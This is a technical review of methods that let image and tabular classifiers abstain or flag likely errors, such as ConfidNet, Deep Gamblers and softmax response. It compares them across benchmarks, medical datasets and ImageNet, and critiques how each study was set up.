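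On CIFAR-100 the result depends on γ. The table uses γ = 0.5 for the learned score and γ = 2.5 for softmax response, so its two SYNC figures come from different networks. With γ = 2.5 for both, error at 60% coverage was 12.83% with the learned score and 5.38% with softmax response. Mishra and colleagues chose 0.5 and 2.5 for the main comparison using the same kind of error rates that the comparison reports, which favours SYNC somewhat.

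The Deep Gamblers figures also look suspicious. On ImageNet-100, ranking by reservation score lowered the error rate only from 20.78% at full coverage to 17.53% at 10%, so the score barely ordered the images by risk of error. On CIFAR-100, the error rate at 10% coverage was still 9.50%, over seven times what Wu and colleagues found with a less accurate classifier. The most likely explanation is a training failure or a badly chosen payoff. In that case the swap replaced a broken score, and the size of the improvement is little evidence of how much the swap would improve on a reservation score that works.

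The paper reports the ordinary classifier's error only at full coverage. On CIFAR-100 it was 22.27%, against 21.70% for Deep Gamblers in the same comparison, which would fit Feng and colleagues' explanation that the gains come from a better classifier. But the paper's main CIFAR-100 results put Deep Gamblers at 22.39%, slightly worse than the ordinary classifier. On ImageNet-100, Deep Gamblers lowered the error by about one percentage point, from 21.80% to 20.78%. Without the ordinary classifier's error rates at lower coverage, we can't tell whether its softmax response would also have beaten SYNC.

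### The same question under a change of data

All of these experiments test on images from the training collection. An ablation can show which part of a method caused a difference on those images if everything else stayed the same. That part may have a different effect on images from another source, because a new source changes both the classifier's errors and how well each score detects them.

The FD-Shifts benchmark gives some idea of what happens then. Jaeger and colleagues took softmax response from Deep Gamblers networks as well as from ordinary ones, averaged over Monte Carlo dropout passes in both cases. The table gives AURC × 1,000:

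| Test images | Ordinary network, single pass | Ordinary network, dropout average | Deep Gamblers, dropout average | Deep Gamblers, reservation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 89.8 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 7.05 | 11.0 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 101 |
| Camelyon | 10.1 | 6.93 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Camelyon, another hospital | 143 | 151 | 273 | 218 |

On convolutional networks, softmax response from Deep Gamblers training had the best AURC of all the scores for ordinary test images from CIFAR-100, BREEDS and SVHN. Jaeger and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the loss may improve the softmax output. The gain is small, however. On CIFAR-100, AURC fell from 70.2 to 66.3, but dropout averaging on an ordinary network already reaches 67.0. Deep Gamblers training did better than that baseline in seven of the twelve tests on known classes and worse in five.

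The source of the gain also varies by dataset. On BREEDS, the two kinds of network ranked their predictions equally well, with a failure AUROC of 94.3%, but Deep Gamblers was half a percentage point more accurate. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was practically the same, and Deep Gamblers ranked its predictions slightly better.

The last two columns differ in more than the score. One uses dropout averaging and the other doesn't, and their payoffs differ (20 and 12 on CIFAR-100, 10 and 2.2 on BREEDS), so the scores come from different networks. The large gaps on those data sets are consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding, but they don't isolate the effect of the score.

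On Camelyon, an ablation run only on familiar data would have been badly misleading. On tissue from the training hospitals, Deep Gamblers training lowered the AURC of dropout-averaged softmax response by 38%, from 6.93 to 4.30, through both higher accuracy (96.5% against 95.2%) and better ranking. On tissue from another hospital, it raised the AURC by 81%, with accuracy of 65.2% against 73.6% for the ordinary network and failure AUROC of 62.8% against 70.0%. The networks were trained with a payoff of 10, at which an ideal gambler never abstains on a two-class problem, so it isn't clear that the abstention output contributed to the reversal. The instability of Camelyon results may partly explain it. On the new hospital's tissue, the reservation score had a lower AURC than softmax response from the Deep Gamblers networks (218 against 273), but it came from different networks, which were trained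 with a payoff of 2.2 and were right 69.5% of the time.

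## Independent comparisons on tabular and medical data

The original tests of these methods mostly used small photographs, but a classifier that can abstain would be just as useful for loan applications or X-rays. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 data sets in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. By their count, earlier studies of selective classification had covered at most ten data sets and seven methods.

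The 44 data sets are 24 tables, such as census records and credit histories, and 20 image collections. Twelve of the image collections come from MedMNIST, a family of medical data sets with pictures shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The methods include softmax response, ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet, Self-Adaptive Training, ensembles of ten networks, and two methods by Franc and colleagues. One of those two, REG, trains a second model to predict the classifier's error on each input.

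### Error rates on 44 data sets

To compare tasks of different difficulty, Pugnana and colleagues divide a method's selective risk by the error rate of always guessing the most common class on the same inputs. Zero is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than guessing. The table gives one of the two best and one of the two worst methods for each kind of data, with the relative error at 99% target coverage and then at 70%:

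| Data | Among the best | Among the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class tables (18) | Softmax response, 0.511 → 0.393 | Deep Gamblers, 0.632 → 0.559 |
| Two-class images (6) | Ensemble with softmax response, 0.378 → 0.228 | Deep Gamblers, 0.565 → 0.582 |
| Tables with more classes (6) | Self-Adaptive Training with softmax response, 0.158 → 0.096 | REG, 0.211 → 0.203 |
| Images with more classes (14) | Ensemble with softmax response, 0.189 → 0.126 | REG, 0.276 → 0.279 |

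Across all two-class data, softmax response from a single network did about as well as the ensemble of ten (0.363 for softmax response and 0.365 for the ensemble at 70% coverage). On data with more classes, the ensemble did slightly better, with 0.117 against 0.127 for softmax response.

Deep Gamblers was already far behind at 99% coverage, where a method rejects almost nothing, so much of its problem lies in the classifier rather than the reservation score. The choice of payoff may be the cause. Pugnana and colleagues searched payoffs from 1 up to the number of classes, and on several two-class tables they selected 2. At that payoff, betting everything in proportion to the class probabilities does as well as holding some back, so the loss doesn't determine the reservation score. Below 2, training can produce a model that abstains on everything. The published list of settings includes a warm-up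 period for Self-Adaptive Training but none for Deep Gamblers. For two-class data, the search range also excluded 2.2, the payoff FD-Shifts had used on Camelyon.

REG came last or nearly last, although in theory predicting errors directly should give a proper score. REG also learns from examples that the classifier has not trained on, which avoids the shortage of errors. Setting aside half the training data for this weakens the classifier, but that can't fully explain the result. On data with more than two classes, REG's relative error was 0.256 at both 99% and 70% coverage, so abstaining brought no improvement by this measure.

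To test for significance, Pugnana and colleagues ranked the methods at each coverage and applied the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, which compare average ranks across data sets. The ensemble with softmax response always ranked first, but at every coverage at least nine other methods were not significantly worse. They conclude that most methods perform equally well once the number of data sets grows.

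That conclusion is a little too strong. By the standard formula, with 18 methods and each of the 24 two-class data sets counted once, two average ranks must differ by about 5.4 places to be significantly different under the Nemenyi test, so a method could be consistently somewhat better without reaching significance. Nine methods, including ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet and REG, still did significantly worse than the leaders at one or more coverages. Softmax response and Self-Adaptive Training were not significantly worse at any coverage.

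### Replacing the learned score

Four of the 18 methods replace the learned score with softmax response, as Feng and colleagues proposed. They are versions of SelectiveNet and Self-Adaptive Training, each with and without the entropy term in the loss. The benchmark has no such variant of Deep Gamblers, so it can't show whether the reservation score made a weak classifier worse.

SelectiveNet fell significantly behind the leaders at some coverages when it used its own selection head, but not when it used softmax response. When Pugnana and colleagues added the entropy term, SelectiveNet fell behind with either score. Self-Adaptive Training kept up with the leaders in every version.

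On the adult data set, a table of census records, the swap lowered Self-Adaptive Training's error rate at 70% target coverage from 5.5% to 4.4%. SelectiveNet's error rate stayed at 4.5%, and ConfidNet's was 5.6%. The effect was much larger for the ensemble of ten networks. Ranking its predictions by how much the networks disagreed gave an error rate of 11.8%, only slightly below the 13.0% at 99% coverage, while ranking them by the average softmax response gave 2.4%. The two rankings gave much closer results on image data.

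### Target coverage and rare classes

All the methods except the two cross-validated ones set their thresholds on held-out data, and most came close to their target coverage. On two-class data, ConfidNet met the target exactly only 40% of the time, the lowest rate of any method, but even an unbiased threshold would fall short about half the time by chance.

On the data with more classes, softmax response and three other methods never missed the target when Pugnana and colleagues allowed a shortfall of two percentage points. At five points, only ConfidNet and the softmax version of SelectiveNet still missed it on some data. Pugnana and colleagues don't explain why ConfidNet did. One possibility is that a poorly trained head gives nearly the same score to many inputs, so that a tiny change in the threshold accepts or rejects a large group at once.

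Holding the error rate to a target was harder. Pugnana and colleagues applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, which should keep the error rate within the target with 99.9% probability. The strictest target was a tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common class. At that target, REG made on average three times as many errors as allowed, and SelectiveNet with the entropy term and softmax response made 1.8 times as many. The ensemble with softmax response kept its error rate at about a third of the target.

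The learned scores also rejected a disproportionate share of rare-class cases. On seven two-class data sets where the rarer class makes up at most a quarter of the cases, Pugnana and colleagues divided that class's share of accepted inputs by its share overall. At 70% coverage the ratio was 0.375 for SelectiveNet and 0.413 for Deep Gamblers, the two lowest. If 20% of patients have a disease, a ratio of 0.375 means that only 7.5% of the accepted cases do. The system then looks accurate partly because it has rejected most of the patients with the disease. Most other methods had a milder form of the same bias. Only two methods designed to preserve the ranking of the two classes avoided it.

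### Noise and unfamiliar images

Pugnana and colleagues also tested the image classifiers on pictures made of random pixels, which an ideal method would always reject. No method did so on every data set. The two best were ensembles. The one that abstains when its networks disagree accepted 22% of the noise images on average over all target coverages, and the one that uses softmax response accepted 35%. On TissueMNIST, which contains microscope images of kidney cells, most methods accepted nearly all the noise images, though REG rejected every one.

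REG's success with noise did not extend to real images from other collections, where it was clearly the worst method. At 70% target coverage, a CIFAR-10 ensemble with softmax response still accepted 5.7% of CIFAR-100 images, and every method without an ensemble accepted more than 8%. Classifiers trained on handwritten digits or house numbers accepted far fewer unfamiliar images. Eleven of the sixteen methods tested accepted fewer than 1% of them, and SelectiveNet, trained on house numbers, rejected them all at the two lowest coverages.

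Pugnana and colleagues suggest that these methods detect inputs near the border between two classes but can assign high confidence to inputs far from any border, even those unlike the training data. They propose adding a separate test for novelty. A confidence head trained only on familiar images has the same weakness.

### What breadth costs in tuning

With 44 data sets, one lucky result can't make a method look good overall, as Camelyon did for ConfidNet in FD-Shifts. But using so many data sets leaves less time to tune each method on each one. Pugnana and colleagues gave most methods 20 tuning trials per data set, and tuning still took more than 15 days on some of the larger data sets. For Deep Gamblers, those 20 trials had to cover the payoff as well as the learning rate, the optimiser and other settings.

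The benchmark's rule for choosing the winning trial probably did more harm. It selected the settings with the highest validation accuracy among those that came within five percentage points of the target coverage. ConfidNet's head has no influence on the classifier's accuracy, so this rule doesn't favour good heads over bad ones. The search included learning rates for the head as low as 10⁻⁸, and the published settings for several image datasets use 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a head that starts from random values would barely change during training. The benchmark's description of ConfidNet also mentions only a head on an unchanged network, without the fine-tuned second encoder that produced most of the gain on CIFAR-10.

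ConfidNet's poor results are therefore weak evidence about how well a carefully trained confidence head can perform. They better indicate how the method performs under a general tuning procedure, which favours softmax response because tuning it for accuracy is usually enough.

The comparison was also too broad for Pugnana and colleagues to repeat the training. They used one split of each data set and one network design, and resampled only the test examples, 100 times. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. They also acknowledge that decision trees usually beat neural networks on tabular data.

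### Six medical tasks

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) ran a narrower but more tightly controlled comparison in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. They tested nine confidence scores, including ConfidNet but not Deep Gamblers, on six kinds of medical image: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. The smallest dataset had 780 images, and the retinal dataset had almost 90,000.

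They used the same network design and dropout training throughout so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. They trained each network five times and measured failure AUROC, as well as the share of errors a score misses when it flags 20% of correct predictions.

None of the nine scores consistently beat softmax response, and Bernhardt and colleagues name ConfidNet among the computationally heavy methods that failed to do so. They published the results for the individual scores as box plots, without exact figures for ConfidNet. Failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every data set, so the scores contained useful information, but the share of missed errors remained very high on most data sets. The overall result was the same with two other network designs, though they left ConfidNet out of that check because of how much computation it needs.

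Two details of the set-up worked against ConfidNet. Bernhardt and colleagues followed the original code for the head but, as in the larger benchmark, did not fine-tune the encoder. On the X-ray and retinal tasks, they also moved the classifier's decision threshold from one half to a value that gave a 20% false-positive rate on the validation set.

Moving the threshold makes true class probability an unreliable guide to correctness. Suppose the classifier reports disease whenever its probability exceeds 0.2, and it gives 0.3 to both a healthy patient and a sick one. It reports disease for both. The report is wrong for the healthy patient, whose true class probability is 0.7, and right for the sick patient, whose true class probability is 0.3. Even a perfect estimate of true class probability would therefore rank the error above the correct prediction. The softmax baseline in this study uses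 the probability of the reported class, which is 0.3 for both patients, so it at least marks both predictions as doubtful. Hospitals often have good reason to move the threshold, because a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. In that case, it is better to train the head on right-or-wrong labels.

### Medical images from other sources

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, extended the FD-Shifts approach to four medical tasks. A silent failure is a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. They corrupted images and held back some hospitals, laboratory batches or disease types for testing. The table gives AURC in per cent, averaged over three training runs (lower is better):

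| Test images | Softmax response | Dropout average | ConfidNet | Reservation score | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-rays, corrupted | 18.6 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 18.4 |
| Chest X-rays, other sources | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| Skin lesions | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Skin lesions, corrupted | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.979 | 1.46 | 1.08 |
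| Skin lesions, other clinics | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 1.32 | 0.882 |
| Skin lesions, new types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| Cell microscopy, corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| Cell microscopy, other batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Lung nodules | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Lung nodules, corrupted | 8.18 | 7.13 | 7.50 | 8.95 | 9.41 |
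| Lung nodules, new types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 20.2 |

ConfidNet beats softmax response in five of the thirteen tests, the reservation score does so in four, and DeVries and Taylor's score does so in five. ConfidNet beats the dropout average in only one test, by 0.03. Bungert and colleagues conclude that no published method beat softmax response across a realistic range of failures. Jaeger and colleagues had reached the same conclusion on mostly non-medical images, but the two groups share members and methods, so the studies are not fully independent.

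ConfidNet's results again depend more on the data set than on the shift. In eight of the nine shifted tests, ConfidNet beat softmax response if and only if it had done so on ordinary images from the same data set. The exception was the test on new types of lung nodule. The reservation score's lead on ordinary cell and nodule images was less durable, and remained in only one of the four shifted versions.

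The microscopy results resemble ConfidNet's failure on the camera-trap images in FD-Shifts. ConfidNet was already far behind on ordinary images, so its confidence head had probably not learned its task. The skin and nodule tasks each have two classes, as does Camelyon, where ConfidNet did so well. Here it won on nodules but lost on skin, so having two classes isn't enough to ensure that it does well.

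Bungert and colleagues found that for Deep Gamblers networks, softmax response averaged over dropout passes had a lower (better) AURC than the reservation score in eleven of thirteen tests. It also had the best result of all the scores on ordinary X-ray, cell and nodule images, but the advantage mostly disappeared under distribution shift. In their example of a misclassified image from another clinical centre, softmax response was low and would have caught the error, while the reservation score indicated high confidence.

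Averages over a type of shift also hide changes in ranking between datasets. DeVries and Taylor's score was the best on skin images from a New York cancer centre but did poorly on those from a Barcelona hospital. A score that works on one hospital's images may therefore not work on another's.

Bungert and colleagues examined ConfidNet's silent failures on the New York skin data. Some were malignant lesions that were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and the classifier's features placed them deep among the benign lesions. A confidence head that uses similar features is unlikely to detect these errors. But most of the silent failures lay near the border between the classes, where ConfidNet should have given low scores but did not.

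Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared softmax response with a consistency score, which measures whether a prediction stays the same under small rotations, blur and similar changes. On clean natural and medical images, the consistency score detected errors less well than softmax response in every family of networks they tested. It did help on natural images with added noise, but not on kinds of shift it had not been fitted on.

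### Evidence from working systems

There appears to be no published study of ConfidNet or Deep Gamblers in a deployed system. The closest case is a deep abstaining classifier that reads text instead of images. Like Deep Gamblers, it has an extra abstention output, but it uses a different loss. According to *Global Explainability of A Deep Abstaining Classifier for Cancer Pathology Reports*, it was trained and evaluated on 1.04 million hand-labelled examples and automatically annotates pathology reports for cancer registries of the US National Cancer Institute. For each report, it predicts the cancer's site, subsite, tissue type, side of the body and behaviour.

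Hanson and Hsu state that the registry system codes 23–27% of reports automatically, with over 98% accuracy across all these items. Hanson (2024) puts the share at about 32%, or 270,000 reports. So abstention can be useful in practice even when the system leaves most cases to people. It is unclear from these figures how much the trained abstention output contributes, because a better classifier or a different threshold could also have raised the share. *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* compared several other selective methods with the registries' own abstaining classifier and found that all of them met or exceeded the target accuracy.

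Softmax response needs checking at each new site too. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a softmax threshold chosen for 95% accuracy on retinal photographs gave 94.7% accuracy at 88% coverage on test images from the original data. On two outside collections, the same threshold gave 85.0% accuracy at 67% coverage on one and 66.5% accuracy at 59% coverage on the other. The system abstained more often on the unfamiliar images, but not nearly often enough to maintain its accuracy.

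## Tests on ImageNet and with vision transformers

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is far larger than most of the datasets discussed so far, and many of the best classifiers for it are vision transformers. Moving from a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to a transformer on ImageNet therefore changes the number of classes, the classifier's accuracy and the architecture at once. If a confidence head fails in the new setting, any of these three changes could be the cause.

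### ConfidNet-style predictors on ImageNet

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) followed ConfidNet's general plan in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*. They froze a trained classifier, then trained a second, pretrained network with a new one-number output to predict whether the classifier was right. The classifiers were the transformer ViT-B/16, which was right on 83.9% of the 50,000 validation images, and the convolutional ResNet-50, which was right on 68.7%. Each network also served as the predictor for both classifiers, giving four pairings.

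They compared four losses. One was ConfidNet's squared error on the true class probability (TCP). Cross-entropy and focal loss used right-or-wrong labels, as did their own steep slope loss. For those three, the predictor accepts a prediction if its confidence is above 0.5 and rejects it otherwise. For TCP, it accepts above 0.5 but rejects only below 1/K, which is 0.001 on ImageNet. Each cell gives the share of correct predictions accepted, then the share of wrong predictions rejected, in per cent:

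| Loss | ViT judges ViT | ViT judges ResNet | ResNet judges ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.99 / 0.02 | 99.90 / 0.20 | 100.00 / 0.00 |
| Focal loss | 99.15 / 1.35 | 93.66 / 7.71 | 99.86 / 0.08 |
| TCP | 99.73 / 0.00 | 94.25 / 0.00 | 99.23 / 0.00 |
| Steep slope | 87.52 / 38.27 | 68.32 / 67.53 | 79.20 / 42.09 |

When a ResNet was trained to predict whether ViT's classifications were correct, it accepted every correct one under each of the first three losses. With cross-entropy and focal loss, it also accepted every wrong one. Luo and colleagues conclude that these losses overfit because correct predictions dominate the training data, so the predictor accepts nearly everything.

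### Failing at a threshold and failing to rank

A confidence head can rank predictions well even if it rejects none of them at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of being right on each of 800 easy images and a 60% chance on each of 200 hard ones. A perfect head would output 0.95 for the easy images and 0.6 for the hard ones, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept everything, including all 120 expected errors. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the hard images, which account for 80 of those errors. The failure AUROC is 0.77 whatever the threshold.

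The rule for TCP is even less informative, since hardly any head will output a value below 0.001. On CIFAR-10, where the cut-off is 0.1, the original ConfidNet model rejects 0% of wrong predictions by this rule, although its failure AUROC is 92.1%. An output of 0.3 counts as neither accepted nor rejected, so the zeros in the TCP row don't show that the predictor gave the errors high confidence.

The failure AUROC, in per cent, shows how well the predictors ranked:

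| Loss | ViT judges ViT | ViT judges ResNet | ResNet judges ViT | ResNet judges ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| Focal loss | 52.4 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 51.4 |
| TCP | 60.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 62.7 |
| Steep slope | 73.7 | 74.3 | 64.3 | 67.9 |

Random scores would get 50%, so cross-entropy and focal loss failed to rank correct predictions above errors, and no choice of threshold would have fixed that. TCP did only slightly better than random.

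Luo and colleagues retrained the cross-entropy predictor with errors counting 5, 10, 15 or 20 times as much as correct predictions. The share of wrong predictions rejected rose from 0.02% with no extra weight to 55.5% with a weight of 10 and 99.5% with a weight of 20. But the share of correct predictions accepted fell from 99.99% to 46.0% and then 0.3%, and failure AUROC stayed between 50.8% and 52.1%. The weights moved all the scores across the threshold together without getting better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

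### The steep slope loss

The steep slope loss first squeezes the predictor's raw output z into the range from −1 to 1:

s = z / (1 + |z|)

It then penalises correct and wrong predictions along two opposite curves:

loss for a correct prediction = exp(−a × s) − exp(−a)

loss for a wrong prediction = exp(b × s) − exp(−b)

The constants a and b set how steep the curves are. (The signs here follow the paper's description, in which correct predictions move towards high z. Its printed formula reverses them.) For ViT-B/16, a is 1 and b is 3. The loss is then 4.4 for trusting a wrong prediction with z = 1, and 1.3 for distrusting a correct one with z = −1. Cross-entropy gives a loss of 1.3 for both mistakes.

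The formula also shows what a perfectly trained predictor would do, although Luo and colleagues don't derive this. If a prediction has probability q of being right, the expected loss is lowest at

s = log[a × q / (b × (1 − q))] / (a + b)

as long as this lies between −1 and 1. It rises with q, so the ideal output ranks predictions by their chance of being right. With a = 1 and b = 3, it passes zero at q = 0.75, whereas under cross-entropy the corresponding point is 0.5. A perfect steep slope predictor would therefore reject every prediction with less than a 75% chance of being right, and a user of cross-entropy could get the same result by moving the threshold to 0.75. The ideal output also stops rising at about q = 0.994, so the loss gives no reason to rank the very safest predictions among themselves.

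The different threshold can explain why the new loss rejects more errors, but not why failure AUROC rose from 51.6% to 73.7%. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to the shape of the loss, which pushes the two groups further apart. They also derive a bound on the difference between training loss and expected loss on new images, which requires the loss to have a maximum. They say that the TCP loss has no maximum, but if the head ends in a sigmoid, as ConfidNet's does, its squared error can't exceed 1. The steep slope loss can reach 20 with b = 3, so the same argument would give ConfidNet the tighter bound.

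Another possibility is that the predictors using the other losses were poorly trained. Each predictor had only one pass through the training data, at a very low learning rate, whereas ConfidNet's head originally had 100 passes. The average gradient under the steep slope loss was two to four times as large as under the others, so the predictor using it may have learned more in the same time. However, Luo and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings to suit cross-entropy and focal loss.

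A class-balanced version of focal loss closed most of the gap to the steep slope result, with a failure AUROC of 69.5% when a ViT estimated the confidence of a ViT classifier and 73.8% when it did so for a ResNet. Class balancing is meant to give more weight to the rarer group. But with the setting Luo and colleagues report, its standard formula weights any two groups of more than about 10,000 examples almost equally, and a classifier should make more errors than that on 1.2 million images. The improvement from 52.4% to 69.5% is therefore hard to attribute to balancing, and suggests that the plain version was fragile.

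The paper's AUPR-Error figures for ImageNet look too unreliable to use. With ViT as both the classifier and the confidence estimator, the steep slope loss had the worst AUPR-Error, at 10.3%, despite having the best failure AUROC. Random scores would get about 16%, and the worst possible ordering would get 8.5%. A result so close to the minimum suggests that the calculation ranked the predictions in reverse.

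### Stylised, adversarial and blurred images

Luo and colleagues then tested the ViT predictor and ViT classifier on changed versions of the validation images. Style transfer repainted one set, and an attack altered another specifically to fool the classifier. Four more sets had blur at the highest of five levels. The predictors had no further training:

| Test images | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, TCP | AUROC, steep slope | Steep slope: correct accepted / wrong rejected |
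|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.9% | 51.6% | 60.1% | 73.7% | 87.5% / 38.3% |
| Stylised | 15.9% | 49.1% | 57.3% | 67.7% | 44.4% / 81.2% |
| Adversarial | 6.2% | 51.3% | 55.8% | 65.4% | 87.1% / 24.3% |
| Defocus blur | 31.8% | 50.1% | 54.3% | 64.3% | 77.8% / 37.3% |
| Glass blur | 28.8% | 50.3% | 58.8% | 70.2% | 62.7% / 66.3% |
| Motion blur | 43.2% | 50.8% | 58.4% | 69.5% | 63.9% / 64.5% |
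| Zoom blur | 39.7% | 54.9% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 71.6% / 57.4% |

Under the shift, the steep slope predictor lost between 3 and 9 points of failure AUROC but stayed at least 8 points ahead of TCP on every set. It therefore kept most of its advantage over the other losses.

The fixed threshold was much less reliable. On unchanged images, the system answered 83% of the time, and 88% of those answers were right. On stylised images, only about 31% of its answers were right, and on adversarial images only 7%, barely above the classifier's overall accuracy.

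### How softmax response compares

Luo and colleagues report softmax response results only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, not for ImageNet, and they copied those figures from the ConfidNet paper. On CIFAR-10, softmax response had a failure AUROC of 91.5%, against 92.1% for TCP and 92.2% for the steep slope loss. On MNIST, at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the steep slope predictor accepted two of the 90 errors, TCP three and softmax response five. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, softmax response rejected only 6.7% of the errors on CIFAR-10.

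*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports failure AUROCs of 87.8% and 86.5% for softmax response on ImageNet, using two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in how they were fine-tuned. Luo and colleagues used another version of the network, so a difference of a point or two would mean little, but their steep slope predictor reached only 73.7% and TCP 60.1%. A predictor that had only learned to copy softmax response would probably have done much better than either.

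The results for softmax response and the steep slope predictor under distribution shift aren't directly comparable. Softmax response on ViT-B/16 averaged 85.4% across 77 shifted test sets, which include both mild and severe corruptions, while the steep slope predictor's 64–71% was measured on the most severe blur. Still, nothing suggests that the steep slope predictor would overtake softmax response there. Any direct test on a transformer would have to compute softmax response at high precision, since rounding can make it look several points worse than it is.

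The ImageNet results show that one loss trains a confidence predictor much better than three others under the same short schedule. They provide no evidence that the predictor is worth using, because the classifier's own softmax response would very likely have ranked the predictions better without any extra training.

### Abstention losses on ImageNet

Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024), in *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach*, compared Deep Gamblers and its relatives more directly at this scale by training them on ImageNet alongside a new method, ReVaR. ReVaR uses a second network, the scorer, to weight each image the classifier learns from. After every 15 updates, it adjusts the scorer so that the classifier would have lower cross-entropy and vary less between dropout passes on held-out images. At test time, the scorer's output serves as the measure of uncertainty,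 and the system abstains when it is high.

The table gives accuracy on the accepted images:

| Coverage | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training | SelectiveNet | ReVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.44% | 75.31% | 75.02% | 75.21% |
| 80% | 82.06% | 82.12% | 81.78% | 83.38% |
| 60% | 87.27% | 87.16% | 87.74% | 87.64% |
| 50% | 90.53% | 90.12% | 90.22% | 91.67% |
| 40% | 95.27% | 95.34% | 95.19% | 96.22% |

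The three older methods are within a percentage point of each other at every coverage. At 40% coverage, ReVaR makes about a fifth fewer errors than they do, although its classifier is no more accurate.

Softmax response is missing from this table, but Jain and colleagues include it in a summary of the whole curve, the area under accuracy plotted against coverage. Higher is better:

| Method | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet |
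|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 93.10 | 86.20 |
| Deep Gamblers | 93.50 | 86.90 |
| SelectiveNet | 93.60 | 86.80 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 94.12 | 87.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.20 | 87.30 |
| ReVaR | 94.95 | 88.20 |

Softmax response comes last here, although Feng and colleagues found that it beat the learned scores when both came from the same network. Both findings could be true, because Jain and colleagues don't report softmax response from the Deep Gamblers or SelectiveNet networks on ImageNet. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs no abstention output, beat all three older abstention methods.

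There are also reasons to doubt the baseline results. At 50% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training had an error rate of 9.9% here, against 6.8% in earlier results from Feng and colleagues, even though their classifier was less accurate at full coverage. ReVaR's 8.3% is also higher than 6.8%. With Deep Gamblers, accuracy drops abruptly. The most confident 40% of images were classified correctly 95% of the time, but the next tenth only 72% of the time and the tenth after that 71%. With a good ranking, accuracy would fall much more gradually.

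ReVaR also had an advantage in data, because its scorer was trained on the 50,000 labelled ImageNet validation images. The labels of ImageNet's official test set are not public, so most researchers report results on the validation images. If Jain and colleagues did too, the scorer was trained on the same images used to test it. They did control for the extra network by giving the baselines a larger classifier, ResNet-101. That raised Deep Gamblers from 86.9 to 87.6 and cut ReVaR's lead over it from 1.3 points to 0.6.

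In the experiments on artificial data, the scorer gave high weights to inputs that were rare in training but common in the held-out data, and low weights to inputs with noisy labels. Low weights for noisy inputs are sensible in training, but at test time the classifier answers when the score is low. A scorer that behaved this way on photographs would therefore accept the ambiguous images on which the classifier is likely to be wrong. This problem may not arise in practice, since Jain and colleagues found that ranking by the scorer worked better than ranking by the same classifier's softmax response on retinal photographs from another country.

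The comparison on shifted ImageNet data covers only three methods. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, ImageNet-C of corrupted images, and ImageNet-R of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Self-Adaptive Training scored 8.9, 64.2 and 67.1 on the three sets, slightly above Monte Carlo dropout's 8.4, 63.7 and 66.8. ReVaR scored highest, with 10.0, 65.9 and 68.8. Dropout was slightly ahead of Self-Adaptive Training on ordinary ImageNet images, so the shift did not hurt Self-Adaptive Training, the abstention method, more than it hurt dropout. The comparison omits softmax response, so it can't show whether abstention training is worthwhile.

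### Scores on convolutional networks and transformers

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* trains VGG-13 with the methods of ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, and DeVries and Taylor. A fine-tuned transformer is its single fourth setting, so the paper can't show how the gambler's loss affects a transformer.

The largest training dataset in the analysis is TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each dataset and type of test image, the analysis ranks 22 scores over several training runs and identifies a leading group of statistically indistinguishable scores. For ordinary mistakes on VGG-13, this group included softmax response, a form of entropy computed from the softmax output, and the learned confidence scores. On the transformer, softmax response and the entropy score again led, but the learned scores dropped out of the group.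 This counts slightly against learned scores, but the analysis doesn't report how far they fell behind the leaders.

Different scores did best on images of unknown classes. On VGG-13, the highest raw class value and a related score did best when the new classes resembled the known ones. For less similar images, the best scores compared an image's features with the typical features or boundaries of the known classes. On the transformer, the best scores for less similar images mostly measured how badly a simplified description of the training features fits the new image.

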